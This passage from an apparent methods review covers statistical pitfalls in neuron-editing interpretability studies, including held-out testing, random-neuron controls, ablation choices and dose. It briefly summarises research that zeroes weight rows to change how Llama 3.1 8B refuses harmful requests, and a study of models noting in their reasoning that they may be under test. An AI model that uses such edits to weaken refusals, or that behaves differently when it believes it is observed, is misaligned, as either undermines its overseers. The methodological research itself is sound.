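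The last of these choices is when to stop collecting data. Someone who tests at the 0.05 level after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19 per cent chance of a false positive. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version extends this far on either side of the average after $n$ runs:

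$$b_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}},\qquad \delta_n=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2n^2}.$$

The $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, the total permitted chance of error, so the researcher uses a little of it at every look. With $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 runs, the margin is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points under the same kind of bound if the researcher had fixed the number of runs in advance. Asiaee also gives a version that adapts to how much the scores vary, which needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in his experiments.

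### The repetition-loop study

Lazaridis and colleagues edited neurons partly because the usual remedy, a repetition penalty, has side effects. The penalty makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, but correct text often has to repeat them. With the penalty at 1.30, E4B corrupted at least 20 of 30 long computer programs.

Their most striking result comes from inverting a single neuron in E2B, neuron 3513 in layer 10. This edit removed all 13 loops on the selection set, but on held-out data it only reduced the number of loops from six to four. On the held-out data, the edited model also reached a natural end less often (in 81 of 96 generations, down from 90), and its lists contained fewer distinct items.

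Luck with the seeds is unlikely to be the main cause of the weaker held-out result, though it looks like the winner's curse. Twelve of the 13 original loops came from one prompt, the request for the 88 constellations, on which the unedited model looped in 12 of 16 generations. At that rate, a useless edit would produce 16 clean generations about once in four billion tries. Even if the true rate were only 50 per cent, it would happen once in 65,536. The edit almost certainly does stop loops on that prompt, but the researchers had selected an edit that suited one request, and it worked much less well on other wordings and other lists. The held-out set changed the prompts and the seeds together, so the experiment can't separate the two causes, but these odds suggest that the change of prompts mattered more.

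The final edits selected by Lazaridis and colleagues did better. They froze the edits, prompts and scripts before looking at any held-out outputs. The held-out set had eight new seeds and six new prompts. Four of these reworded prompts from the selection set, and the other two asked for the US states and the chemical elements. The table shows loops before and after each edit, and the held-out reduction in percentage points with two 95 per cent intervals.

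| Gemma 4 model | Units edited | Selection set, loops in 128 | Held-out set, loops in 96 | Reduction | Interval, resampling generations | Interval, resampling prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 5.2 | 0.0 to 10.4 | −1.0 to 15.6 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | 16.7 | 8.3 to 25.0 | −2.1 to 49.0 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 | 3.1 | −3.1 to 9.4 | −2.1 to 11.5 |
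| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 to 16.7 | 0.0 to 25.0 |

(The 26B model divides most of its feed-forward computation among blocks called experts and uses only some of them for each token. The edit switches three of them off.)

Together, the edits removed 88 per cent of loops on the selection set and 74 per cent on the held-out set, where the total fell from 46 in 384 to 12. The results differed widely between models. The paired p-values are 0.0001 for E4B and 0.002 for 31B, and both remain significant after correction for four tests. They are 0.125 for E2B and 0.51 for 26B. The E2B edit also had harmful side effects. With thinking on, the model reached a natural end in 33 of 48 generations instead of 44, and its lists had about 13 fewer distinct items on average.

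#### Clustering by prompt

The first column of intervals ignores the fact that a prompt that triggers a loop with one seed will often do so with the next. If each prompt has $m$ generations and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two generations from the same prompt, the effective sample size is about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For E4B, the interval in the second column is three times as wide as the one in the first. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the 96 generations give about as much information as ten independent ones. All four intervals include zero, although the one for 31B includes it only as an endpoint.

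Pooled across the models, the edits reduced looping by 8.9 points, with an interval from 1.8 to 18.0. All the loops occurred on the four reworded prompts. The evidence supports an effect on these four requests in more than one wording, but it doesn't show whether the edits prevent loops on other lists, because even the original models didn't loop on the two new ones.

#### Random edits and unstable rankings

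For each model, the researchers also drew five random edits with the same layers, operation and number of units. E4B with thinking off looped in 9 of 48 held-out generations without an edit, in none with the selected edit and in 7 to 10 with the random edits. 31B with thinking on looped 13 times without an edit, 3 times with the selected edit and 5 to 11 times with the random edits. The selected edit also reduced looping more than all five random edits in E4B with thinking on and in E2B with thinking off. It did not stand out from the random edits in 26B or in E2B with thinking on, and 31B with thinking off hardly looped. Five random draws can't give a p-value below one in six, so these comparisons are suggestive at best.

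The rankings that supplied the candidate neurons were unstable. Lazaridis and colleagues captured six loops from each of two models, E4B and 31B, and ranked the neurons anew for each loop. For two loops from the same prompt, the rank correlation averaged 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The overlap between the top 100 neurons averaged 0.10 and 0.21. Chance would give 0.01 at most, so the rankings aren't pure noise, but a different loop would have produced a mostly different list. In all twelve loops, the layer with the strongest effect differed from the one the researchers had edited.

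In effect, the researchers therefore chose the neurons by testing edits on whole generations, most clearly in E2B. Zeroing the feed-forward block of layer 13 at the loop cut the probability of the repeated word from 0.99997 to 0.017, while zeroing neuron 3513 in layer 10 changed it by less than 0.0001. The researchers chose layer 10 because edits there gave the lowest loop rates. They attribute the mismatch to a small effect that accumulates over hundreds of tokens. This explanation may be right, but they proposed it after the search.

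#### Longer outputs

All these tests stopped at 1,536 tokens. When the researchers allowed 4,000 to 8,000 tokens on the three hardest prompts, the edits still worked in E2B and E4B, but the larger models began to fail by endlessly correcting themselves over a fact they could not recall, rather than by repeating a phrase. In 48 generations, the edit to 31B cut exact loops from 24 to 10, but cases of endless self-correction rose from 6 to 26. Total failures rose from 32 to 38 in 31B and from 34 to 39 in 26B. The researchers had selected the edits for a low loop count in short outputs.

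#### Qwen and LFM

The most convincing test on fresh data comes from outside the Gemma family. For Qwen3.5-4B, Lazaridis and colleagues began with a declared grid of two layers, two operations and five set sizes, and refined the choice on 108 further prompts. They settled on inverting 100 neurons in layer 12, which cut loops on those prompts from 58 to 37. On 400 new prompts, the same edit cut loops from 74 to 42 by their own detector ($p=0.00045$) and from 181 to 104 by Antidoom's ($p<10^{-10}$). The relative reduction was 36 per cent on the selection prompts and 43 per cent on the new ones, so the effect didn't shrink. This edit probably held up where the one-neuron edit did not because it was chosen on 108 different prompts, and an edit can't do well on that many by suiting one of them.

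The edit was still a partial fix. It removed a loop flagged by Antidoom's detector in 111 outputs, but 54 of those still ran to the token limit. A training method designed to prevent repetition removed every detected loop from the same 400 outputs, though many of those also ran to the limit.

The test on LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, a small model from Liquid AI, used too few held-out generations to show whether the effect survives. The edit reduced the number that looped from 4 of 9 to 1 of 9 ($p=0.25$), and one of five random edits did equally well.

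### Fresh data and frozen choices

The basic remedy is to divide the data before the search begins. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) uses three parts to test whether a model that has followed a misleading hint draws on its internal record of that hint when it later explains its answer. Eftekharizadeh used 202 questions to develop the methods, 298 to settle remaining choices such as the layer, and 1,616 for the final test, which he analysed once. Researchers can revise a method as often as they like on the first part. If they replace it after it fails on the third, the test data become selection data and they need new test data.

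Eftekharizadeh adds two rules that the repetition-loop search on E2B would have broken. A researcher should not choose the layer by where the intervention works, or raise the strength until the output changes. These rules are stricter than necessary for an engineer who only wants fewer loops, because a clean held-out test measures the benefit no matter how the edit was found. They matter more for someone who wants to interpret the layer or the strength.

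Testing the best edit once on fresh data removes the bias, but it uses up data. When fresh data are scarce, researchers can report the average score of all the finalists instead of the best score. *Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of model compression, takes this approach for its main comparison because the best seed's validation score would be too optimistic. The average is a fair measure of the method, but readers learn little from it about the particular edit an engineer would use.

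A held-out set also protects only against the kinds of overfitting it can reveal. Testing the one-neuron edit with new seeds on old prompts would have made it look much better. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. It checks each suspected side-effect on held-out prompts, but its findings still depend on the bank of prompts, so it also tests them on samples from other contexts. With only six prompts, resampling by prompt can show how uncertain a result is but can't reduce that uncertainty.

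### Correcting for the size of the search

A researcher can also estimate how good a result the search would produce if there were nothing to find. One way is to shuffle the labels that mark which texts show the behaviour, then repeat the whole search, including the choice of layer, strength and number of neurons. After many shuffles, the researcher compares the real result with the best result from each shuffled search. This permutation test automatically accounts for correlations between neurons, since the shuffled searches use the same neurons. It fails if the researcher shuffles the labels only for the last step, because the earlier choices will already have used the true labels. The test takes a lot of computation when every candidate edit requires hundreds of full generations.

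Eftekharizadeh's study shows why researchers need to repeat the whole procedure on shuffled labels. In one model he found a direction in the internal state that predicted the hint very well, and editing along it had a larger effect than editing along a random direction of matching geometry. The difference held on the test questions with all three seeds. But when he shuffled the labels and fitted a new direction the same way, editing along it reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so most of the effect had survived on fresh data without being specific to the hint.

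Lazaridis and colleagues drew the random edits to Gemma once, whereas they chose the selected edits by searching over many alternatives. Running the same search on randomly ranked neurons, using the selection set, would show how much of the effect came from the ranking and how much from trying many edits.

Formal corrections such as Bonferroni take less computation. Allowing for 430,080 neurons instead of one requires only about 4.5 times as many runs per neuron for the same precision, according to the simple bound behind Asiaee's fixed-size intervals. Most of the computation goes into running all the neurons.

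The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive. A researcher who wants a list of promising units may prefer to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the units selected. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with artificial decoys called knockoffs. It tests which features from a sparse autoencoder, trained on one layer of the small research model Pythia-70M, carry information about whether a film review is positive.

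For every real feature, the method generates a decoy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link to the label beyond what the real features carry. A sparse probe then receives real features and decoys together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight of a real feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its decoy, the score is

$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|.$$

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it. The number of features with scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones have scores above $t$. The method picks the smallest threshold at which

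$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q,$$

where $q$ is the tolerated false-discovery rate. With $q=0.1$, Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 features at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored below $-0.158$.

The method handles correlated features, but its guarantee is narrower than the paper implies. The 10 per cent limit applies to an average over repetitions of the study, so it doesn't establish that at most 10 per cent of these 129 features are false positives. The method also generates its decoys as if the features were normally distributed, but autoencoder features are mostly zero and never negative. Enkhbayar concludes that about 75 per cent of the features carry no relevant signal, but failing to pass a threshold is not evidence of that.

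Enkhbayar first cut 32,768 features to the 512 most active. This doesn't bias the result, since the cut ignored the labels, but it may have discarded rare features that matter. The probe's 77.4 per cent accuracy was measured on its own training data. He notes that the method establishes association, which in this report's terms supports a detection claim. A study that then edits the selected features still has to correct for its choice of edits.

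### Preregistration and exploratory search

Preregistration guards against choices that a statistical correction cannot account for. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied sign errors in mathematics, where a model writes a minus for a plus and otherwise calculates correctly. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the intervention and the criteria for success, and recorded these choices in a version-control system before scoring 2,253 new cases. Of 29 preregistered checks, 23 passed, and they report the six that failed. In Llama 3.3 70B, removing one direction from the model's running state flipped 13 of 14 held-out errors in one task. A late change of criteria cannot explain that result, but with only 14 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 66 to nearly 100 per cent.

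The value of a preregistration depends on its record and its timing. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four preregistered studies of a specialised language model, discloses weaknesses in both. The researchers kept the record of the third study's plan in a private repository with no independent timestamp, and they wrote the plan after they knew the results of the first two studies. Preregistration also does not improve a poor measure. If Lazaridis and colleagues had preregistered loop counts at 1,536 tokens, they would still have missed the endless self-correction.

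Defenders of neuron studies reply that strict rules would stifle the search that produces hypotheses, since nobody could have named neuron 3513 in advance. Critics largely accept this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its demands, and Eftekharizadeh treats repeated revision as the purpose of development data. A paper can also include both exploratory and confirmatory work if the researchers label each. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines automated descriptions of neurons, lists the analyses its researchers had not preregistered and leaves the original decision rules unchanged.

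This reply is sound as long as a paper labels its claims as exploratory wherever it makes them. Lazaridis and colleagues call their search exploratory and describe its results as development evidence. But in their abstract they write that one inverted neuron "suffices" in E2B, in a sentence about the prompts and seeds used for selection. They report the much weaker held-out result for that neuron only later in the paper. A reader of the abstract could easily mistake inverting that neuron for a general fix, and giving both results together would have prevented this.

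## Does the effect exceed what comparable neurons produce?

A test on fresh data can show that an edit works, but not that the choice of neurons mattered. If zeroing ten neurons halves the rate of repetition loops, zeroing ten others might halve it too. Researchers check for this by repeating the intervention on other neurons. How much they learn depends on which comparison neurons they choose, because each choice tests a different rival explanation.

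### What each control rules out

The table runs roughly from the weakest comparison to the strongest.

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model only (no control) | The behaviour was already this rare | Any edit would have done the same |
| Random neurons from anywhere | Removing that many neurons is enough | The targets lie in a sensitive layer |
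| Random neurons from the same layers | Any neurons at that depth would do | The targets are unusually active or have large weights |
| Neurons also matched on activation and output length | Any strong neurons at that depth would do | The targets push together, so their total push is larger |
| A push of equal total size in a random direction | Any disturbance of that size would do | Any direction the model actually uses would do |
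| Neurons whose activations correlate with the targets' | Any neuron carrying the same signal would do | The method finds such neurons in every network |
| The whole procedure on a random network | The method returns impressive neurons whatever the network has learned | Several sets of neurons in the trained network would do |

The studies described so far mostly stop in the upper half. The repetition-loop study matched its random edits on layer, and the keystone study did not match on activation.

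To build a matched set, a researcher pairs each target neuron with another neuron drawn at random from those in the same layer with a similar average $|a_j|$ and output length $\lVert v_j\rVert$. The two sets may still push the model by different amounts. Suppose each of $k$ neurons adds a vector of length $c$. The sum of these vectors has length about $c\sqrt{k}$ if they point in unrelated directions, and $ck$ if they all point the same way. With 100 neurons, the second sum is ten times as long. Neurons selected for one behaviour may well share a direction, so the researcher should also compare $\lVert\sum_j a_jv_j\rVert$ for the two sets.

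A push in a random direction is a weak baseline. In a model whose running state has 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with any given direction, so a later layer that responds to one particular direction will barely respond to the push. Eftekharizadeh's hint direction had a larger effect than random directions of matching geometry, but directions fitted to shuffled labels reproduced most of its effect. A fairer baseline is the output vector of another neuron in the same layer, rescaled to the length of the push being tested, because training has at least given that vector some use.

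The random-network comparison, like the one with random copies of BERT, mainly tests how researchers select neurons.

### Layer-matched controls in an audit of selectors

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) audited seven selectors, which are methods for scoring the parts of a model by importance, in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. The selectors scored individual rows of weight matrices in both attention and feed-forward layers, a broader category than neurons in the sense used here. In one test, they zeroed the 30 per cent of rows that a selector ranked least important. If the selector is good, the model's perplexity should remain low.

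In Llama 3.1 8B, ranking rows by integrated gradients gave a perplexity of 98. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output score back through the network layer by layer, gave 830, and ranking by average activation gave about 140,000. Yet the activation ranking barely changed with the number of sample texts, with a rank correlation of 0.994 between the rankings from eight texts and from 128. A reproducible ranking can therefore be a very bad guide to which rows matter for the model's performance.

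The layer-matched control zeroed the same number of rows in each layer but picked them at random within the layer. With the layer counts of integrated gradients, perplexity rose to 1,301, so that method's choice of rows mattered a great deal. With LRP's layer counts, random rows gave 459, which is *better* than LRP's own 830. On this measure LRP had found good layers to thin out, and its choice of rows within them was worse than chance. Eswar and colleagues compare both controls with a combined ranking that scored 66, so a reader can easily miss this. (LRP did much better at the opposite task of finding the rows whose loss ruins the model.)

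In a harder test, the researchers looked for rows that push the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards complying with harmful requests, zeroed between 1 and 10 per cent of all rows, and counted refusals. For each of five topics, they also zeroed three random sets of rows, matched to the selected set by the number of rows in each layer. On crime, the model refused 92.6 per cent of harmful requests with the selected rows zeroed and an average of 26.4 per cent with random ones zeroed. Across the five topics, the refusal rate was 46 to 77 percentage points higher with the selected rows zeroed than with random ones.

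The model refused 27.4 per cent of hate requests with random masks and 48.8 per cent with no edit, so random damage lowered refusal. Masking the selected rows therefore raised refusal by 54 points over the random control but by only 33 over the unedited model, and a paper should report both numbers. The widest gap, on medical requests, came from zeroing 10 per cent of all rows, and masks of that size also reduced the model's score on school mathematics to zero. The crime result is better evidence because the mask covered only 2 per cent of rows and raised perplexity by no more than 4 points.

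Tuning doesn't explain the difference either. The researchers chose the real mask's settings from 36 combinations and reused them for the layer-matched controls, which gives the real mask an advantage. But they also tuned the settings separately for a random selector, and it never exceeded 38 per cent on any topic.

### Random damage in a study of grammar

In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on English and one of 15 other languages, usually starting with the other language. They then looked for units that respond more strongly to grammatical English sentences than to ungrammatical ones. They zeroed the top 5 per cent in each part of the network, about 3,200 units from the attention and feed-forward blocks, and tested whether the model still preferred the grammatical sentence in each pair. As a control,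 they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen units, using five random seeds.

Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by about 3 per cent, while zeroing random units lowered it by less than 1 per cent. The researchers also applied the method to the coordinates of each layer's output instead of units inside the layer. Zeroing the selected coordinates lowered accuracy too, which would have looked like a second success without the control, but zeroing random coordinates lowered it at least as much.

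Issam and colleagues repeated the experiment with a translation of the grammatical sentence, in the model's other language, placed before each pair. Most of the selected coordinates now came from the last layers. Zeroing them lowered accuracy by nearly 5 per cent, but zeroing random coordinates also did more damage than before. They attribute this to the lack of later layers that could compensate. Part of the 5 per cent drop therefore reflects the model's sensitivity at that depth, and only the excess over the drop from random coordinates can be attributed to the grammar coordinates.

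The researchers' most demanding comparison was between two groups of neurons that had passed the same selection. The first group counted as grammar neurons both with and without the translation, and the second only with it. Zeroing neurons from the first group did more than twice as much damage as zeroing an equal number from the second. A general bias in the selection method can't easily explain that difference, although the two groups may lie at different depths in the model, which could contribute to it. The researchers also ran the method on untrained models to account for how much the models' grammar neurons would overlap without any learning.

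### How many random sets are enough?

Suppose the target neurons are no more effective than a random set. If the researcher tests them alongside $m$ random sets, each of the $m+1$ sets is equally likely to show the largest effect. The targets will come first by luck with probability

$$p_{\min}=\frac{1}{m+1},$$

and no result, however dramatic, can give a lower p-value from ranks alone. If some random sets do as well as the targets, the numerator grows by one for each of them.

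| Random sets | 3 | 5 | 19 | 79 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible p-value | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

A researcher therefore needs at least 19 sets to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing four models with the Bonferroni correction requires at least 79 sets for each model.

With three random masks per topic, the refusal audit can't get a p-value below 0.25 on any single topic. If the topics were independent, the probability of the selected mask beating all three random masks on all five topics by chance would be $0.25^5$, about 0.001, but the rows selected for hate and for crime overlap, so that figure is too low. The alternative is to assume a shape for the distribution of random results. If it is normal, the published mean and maximum for hate give a one-sided p-value between 0.02 and 0.07. This is surprisingly weak evidence given a gap of 54 points,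 because three masks are too few to show how widely random masks vary. The audit needed more random masks rather than more prompts, since it already tested each mask on 500.

Many random sets sound expensive, but each needs few generations. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between random sets and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between generation seeds for one set. With $s$ seeds per set, the average of the controls has variance

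$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{ms}.$$

For a fixed number of runs $ms$, the second term doesn't change and the first shrinks as $m$ grows, so running thirty sets once each is better than running ten sets three times each.

#### Unequal effort

Researchers often test the target neurons more thoroughly than the controls. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, studied models that write in their reasoning that somebody may be testing them. They selected between 1,000 and 30,000 of the 1,769,472 neurons in each model. They ran three generation seeds at every set size for the targets, but one for the random controls in OLMo 3, and one or three, depending on the benchmark, for those in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

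This imbalance doesn't favour either side on average, but it makes the comparison less precise. If one seed has a standard error of $\sigma$, the difference between the mean of three target seeds and one control seed has a standard error of $\sqrt{\sigma^2/3+\sigma^2}\approx1.15\,\sigma$, against $0.82\,\sigma$ with three seeds on each side. A single run also isn't enough to estimate $\sigma$ for the controls, so a graph will show error bars on only the target line. Extra generation seeds wouldn't show what a different set of random neurons would have done.

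Feng and colleagues' choice of control pool is a more serious limitation. They matched the controls to the targets in number and layer, but excluded the 50,000 neurons whose activations differed most between the two kinds of text. The exclusion keeps unselected neurons that resemble the targets out of the control, so the control can't show whether neurons that narrowly missed selection would have worked as well.

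### What to put in a neuron's place

Besides zero and mean ablation, researchers have at least three other ways to replace a neuron's activation.

- **Resample ablation** takes the activation from another text, drawn at random.
- **Peak ablation** uses the neuron's most common activation, which can be far from the mean when a neuron is usually quiet and occasionally very active.
- **Optimal ablation** uses the constant that disturbs the model least.

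Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the last of these and gave a reason for preferring it. Replacing an activation can harm the model by deleting information about the text. It can also harm it by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers may then treat the text as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Someone who wants to know how much a component contributes is interested only in the deletion. Li and Janson therefore choose

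$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\,M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's output on text $x$, $M_a(x)$ is the output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. No replacement that ignores the text can do less damage on average. A random replacement amounts to a mixture of constants, and the best constant in a mixture is at least as good as the mixture's average. Any damage beyond the optimal figure must therefore come from spoofing.

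Zero ablation and mean ablation can pick out different neurons in the same model. Suppose neuron P has an activation of 5 on every text, give or take 0.1, while neuron Q averages zero and varies between −2 and 2. Their output vectors are equally long. Zeroing P changes the running state by about 5 units, and zeroing Q changes it by at most 2. Mean ablation changes it by about 0.1 through P and by up to 2 through Q. A researcher who ranks neurons by the damage from zeroing will probably name P, and one who uses mean ablation will probably name Q. P's activation reveals almost nothing about the text, but later layers were trained with its constant output present, so removing it may disrupt them badly. Zero ablation can therefore make P seem to carry information when the model only depends on its constant output. Mean ablation avoids this error because it leaves that output almost unchanged.

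Li and Janson compared ablation methods in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zeroing, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. By their argument, about nine tenths of the apparent importance under zeroing was spoofing. The methods also ranked the components differently. As a reference, they used the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces each activation with the one from the same sentence with other names. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with this reference, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zeroing.

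The components in that experiment were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. A single neuron makes a much smaller change, so the ablation methods may disagree less about it. That may not hold for neurons with large activations, which many selection methods favour. Optimal ablation also takes extra work, because the researcher must fit $a^*$ on the selection set and fit it separately for every control neuron. Zero ablation is the right test for an engineer who plans to ship a model with certain neurons zeroed, because it is the actual edit.

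Applying the same method to target and control neurons doesn't always make them comparable. Feng and colleagues fixed each target and control neuron at its own average activation over reasoning in which the model does not mention a test. This changes the targets substantially wherever the behaviour occurs, because the researchers had selected neurons whose activation shifts there. It changes the controls little on average, because their average shift is small by construction. The control shows that freezing that many neurons is harmless, but it doesn't test the effect of changing other neurons as much as the targets.

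### Dose

The size of a push matters most when researchers amplify neurons or add their output vectors to the running state. Many do this at a fixed strength. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, argues that a fixed strength makes results impossible to compare. Liu works at Palo Alto Networks, a security company. He writes the intervention as $r+t\,v$, where $r$ is the running state, $v$ the neuron's output vector and $t$ the amount added, and measures the dose by

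$$g=\frac{t\,\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

At $g=1$ the added vector is as long as the state itself. The next layer rescales its input to a standard length, so only the direction of the new state matters. Since $v$ is usually almost perpendicular to $r$, the two form a right triangle, and the cosine between the new state and $v$ is

$$\cos\theta=\frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}.$$

Liu measured this relation in six models and it held to two decimal places.

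Liu's clearest case is neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Given prompts such as "3+4=", the model adds correctly at low doses but multiplies from a cosine of about 0.3 ($g\approx0.31$). Its output starts to degrade at about 0.75 ($g\approx1.1$), and Liu places the collapse near 0.84 ($g\approx1.5$). No judge has to interpret the answers, because the correct product is known. In Qwen3-4B, neuron 347 of layer 25 switched replies from English to Chinese on all 12 test prompts.

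Three neurons with output lengths of 0.5, 2 and 8, in a layer where $\lVert r\rVert=40$, have doses of 0.125, 0.5 and 2 when each is injected at $t=10$. If all three could turn addition into multiplication like the neuron in Llama, the first would appear to do nothing, the second would appear to control the operation and the third would produce gibberish. A researcher would call the third neuron destructive, although at $t=2.5$ it would have behaved like the second.

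Too large a dose ruins the output even when the neuron has nothing to do with the behaviour. Liu injected 24 random neurons in each of several models and recorded the dose at which the text degenerated into repetition. The average was between 1.37 and 1.65 in five Qwen and Llama models, but 0.31 in Gemma 3 4B, where nearly all of the running state's length lies along one dimension. A dose that is safe in Llama can therefore ruin Gemma's output. Controls need the same $g$ as the targets, because random neurons with shorter output vectors will look harmless at the same $t$.

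In Gemma 2 and 3, scaling an activation isn't equivalent to adding the vector directly. These models rescale the feed-forward block's output before adding it to the running state, so multiplying an activation by ten doesn't add ten times as much. In Liu's measurements, no activation, however large, raised the cosine for a single neuron above 0.19.

Dose also explains why a gradient can miss an effective neuron. The gradient is the slope at a dose of zero, and the arithmetic neuron has no visible effect until $g$ reaches about 0.3. That neuron ranked last by gradient in a pool of 61.

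#### Predicting which neurons will work

Liu turns these observations into a "control-window law", under which a neuron can control a behaviour coherently if the behaviour changes at a lower dose than the one that makes the output collapse. He concedes that this is close to a definition. The law's value depends on whether researchers can predict the two doses before they intervene.

Liu tested this on 15 held-out neurons, predicting whether each had such a window, and got 11 right. Ten of the 15 had one, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 10. A method that was right two thirds of the time would get 11 or more about 40 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval for his success rate runs from roughly 48 to 89 per cent, so the method could be useless or very good. All 15 neurons were candidates for controlling refusal, so the test didn't cover arithmetic or language switching.

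Liu says that the verdicts only marginally beat this baseline, and he puts more weight on his predictions of the collapse point, which missed by 0.14 on average on the cosine scale. That error also needs a baseline, and the natural one is a constant guess for each model family, because collapse depends mostly on the family. Researchers can use the formula for $g$ whether or not the law predicts anything.

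### Side effects and positive controls

Comparison neurons show whether the chosen neurons are special. Researchers also need to measure other things to find out whether the effect is confined to the behaviour being studied. They usually measure fluency, using perplexity or the share of distinct word pairs. Written Chinese has no spaces, so a program that splits text at spaces may misclassify a fluent Chinese reply as collapsed output. Liu therefore counted distinct characters in Chinese text.

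Easy checks tend to miss side effects on behaviour close to the target. In the refusal audit, the edits for hate and crime raised perplexity by only 2 to 4 points, and the model refused at most 8 per cent of matched harmless requests. But on a harder benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, refusals rose from 30 per cent to between 57 and 88 per cent. Accuracy in school mathematics fell by 22 to 34 points. The selected rows had an effect that random rows lacked, but it extended well beyond harmful requests.

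Counting only improvements is also misleading. The English-only models in the crosslinguistic study chose the grammatical sentence in about 77 per cent of pairs. If an edit reduced such a model to guessing, the model would get about 11 per cent of all pairs newly right and about 38 per cent newly wrong. Printing only a selection of the corrected examples could make this broken model look improved.

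One useful design is to intervene more strongly on the random neurons, until this raises perplexity as much as intervening on the targets does, and then compare the behaviour. If both interventions reduce loops equally, intervening on the targets is just an efficient way to disrupt the model.

A positive control is an intervention that should have an effect, and it matters most when the result being checked is "no effect". If editing random neurons changes nothing, the neurons may not matter, a bug may have kept the edit from reaching the model, or the measure may be too coarse. Ji and colleagues could rule out the last two explanations because they removed more and more random units until the scores fell to zero. A more direct check is to reproduce a known result. For example, if code injects the arithmetic neuron into Llama 3.1 8B and the model still gets sums right, the code probably has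 a bug. Researchers can also test the selection step by training a behaviour into a few known neurons and checking whether the method finds them.

### When a control is too strict

A control can also lead researchers to reject a valid finding, if the comparison neurons share whatever makes the targets effective. Suppose a researcher matches neurons on layer, activation, output length, output direction and response to the behaviour. The controls will then be near-copies of the targets, so intervening on them will have much the same effect. Epidemiologists call this overmatching. A study of smoking and lung cancer that matched patients on the amount of tar in their lungs would find that smoking makes little difference.

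In the refusal audit, for example, LRP and integrated gradients were each used to choose the top 1 per cent of rows. Of all the rows chosen by either method, only 3 to 6 per cent were chosen by both, compared with about 0.5 per cent expected from random selection. Yet zeroing either set made the model refuse. If Eswar and colleagues had used the integrated-gradients rows as the control for the LRP rows, the LRP rows would have failed the test, even though both sets had a much larger effect than random rows. That failure would refute the claim that refusal depends on LRP's rows in particular, but not the claim that LRP finds rows that matter. The same problem arises when the control neurons are correlated with the targets, especially if a sparse probe has kept only one neuron from a correlated group.

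A comparison can miss a real difference when the controls already have the largest possible effect. If intervening on random neurons in a late layer removes every loop, the target neurons can't remove more, so the two groups will look equal even if the targets have a stronger effect. A weaker intervention on both groups leaves room for a difference to appear.

A sensible rule is to match control neurons to the targets on everything that determines the size of the intervention (number, layer, activation, output vector length and total dose), but not on its effect. Neurons correlated with the targets can be compared separately, to test whether the targets are unique. An engineer who claims only that an edit reduces loops can skip that separate comparison, but still needs to compare the edited model with the unedited one, measure side effects and preferably try a few random edits, since if a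 random edit works equally well, there is no need to search for particular neurons.

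## Does the finding hold in other models, training runs and tasks?

All the controls described so far use a single model. They can show that certain neurons in Llama 3.1 8B matter more than their neighbours, but papers often make claims about language models in general, and those claims need evidence from a sample of models.

### The model as the unit of replication

Running thousands of prompts on one model gives a precise estimate of the average effect in that model, but doesn't show how much the effect varies between models. The variance formula for random control sets applies again, with models in place of sets and prompts in place of seeds. More prompts shrink only the part of the variance that comes from differences between prompts. The part that comes from differences between models stays the same, and it can't be estimated from a single model.

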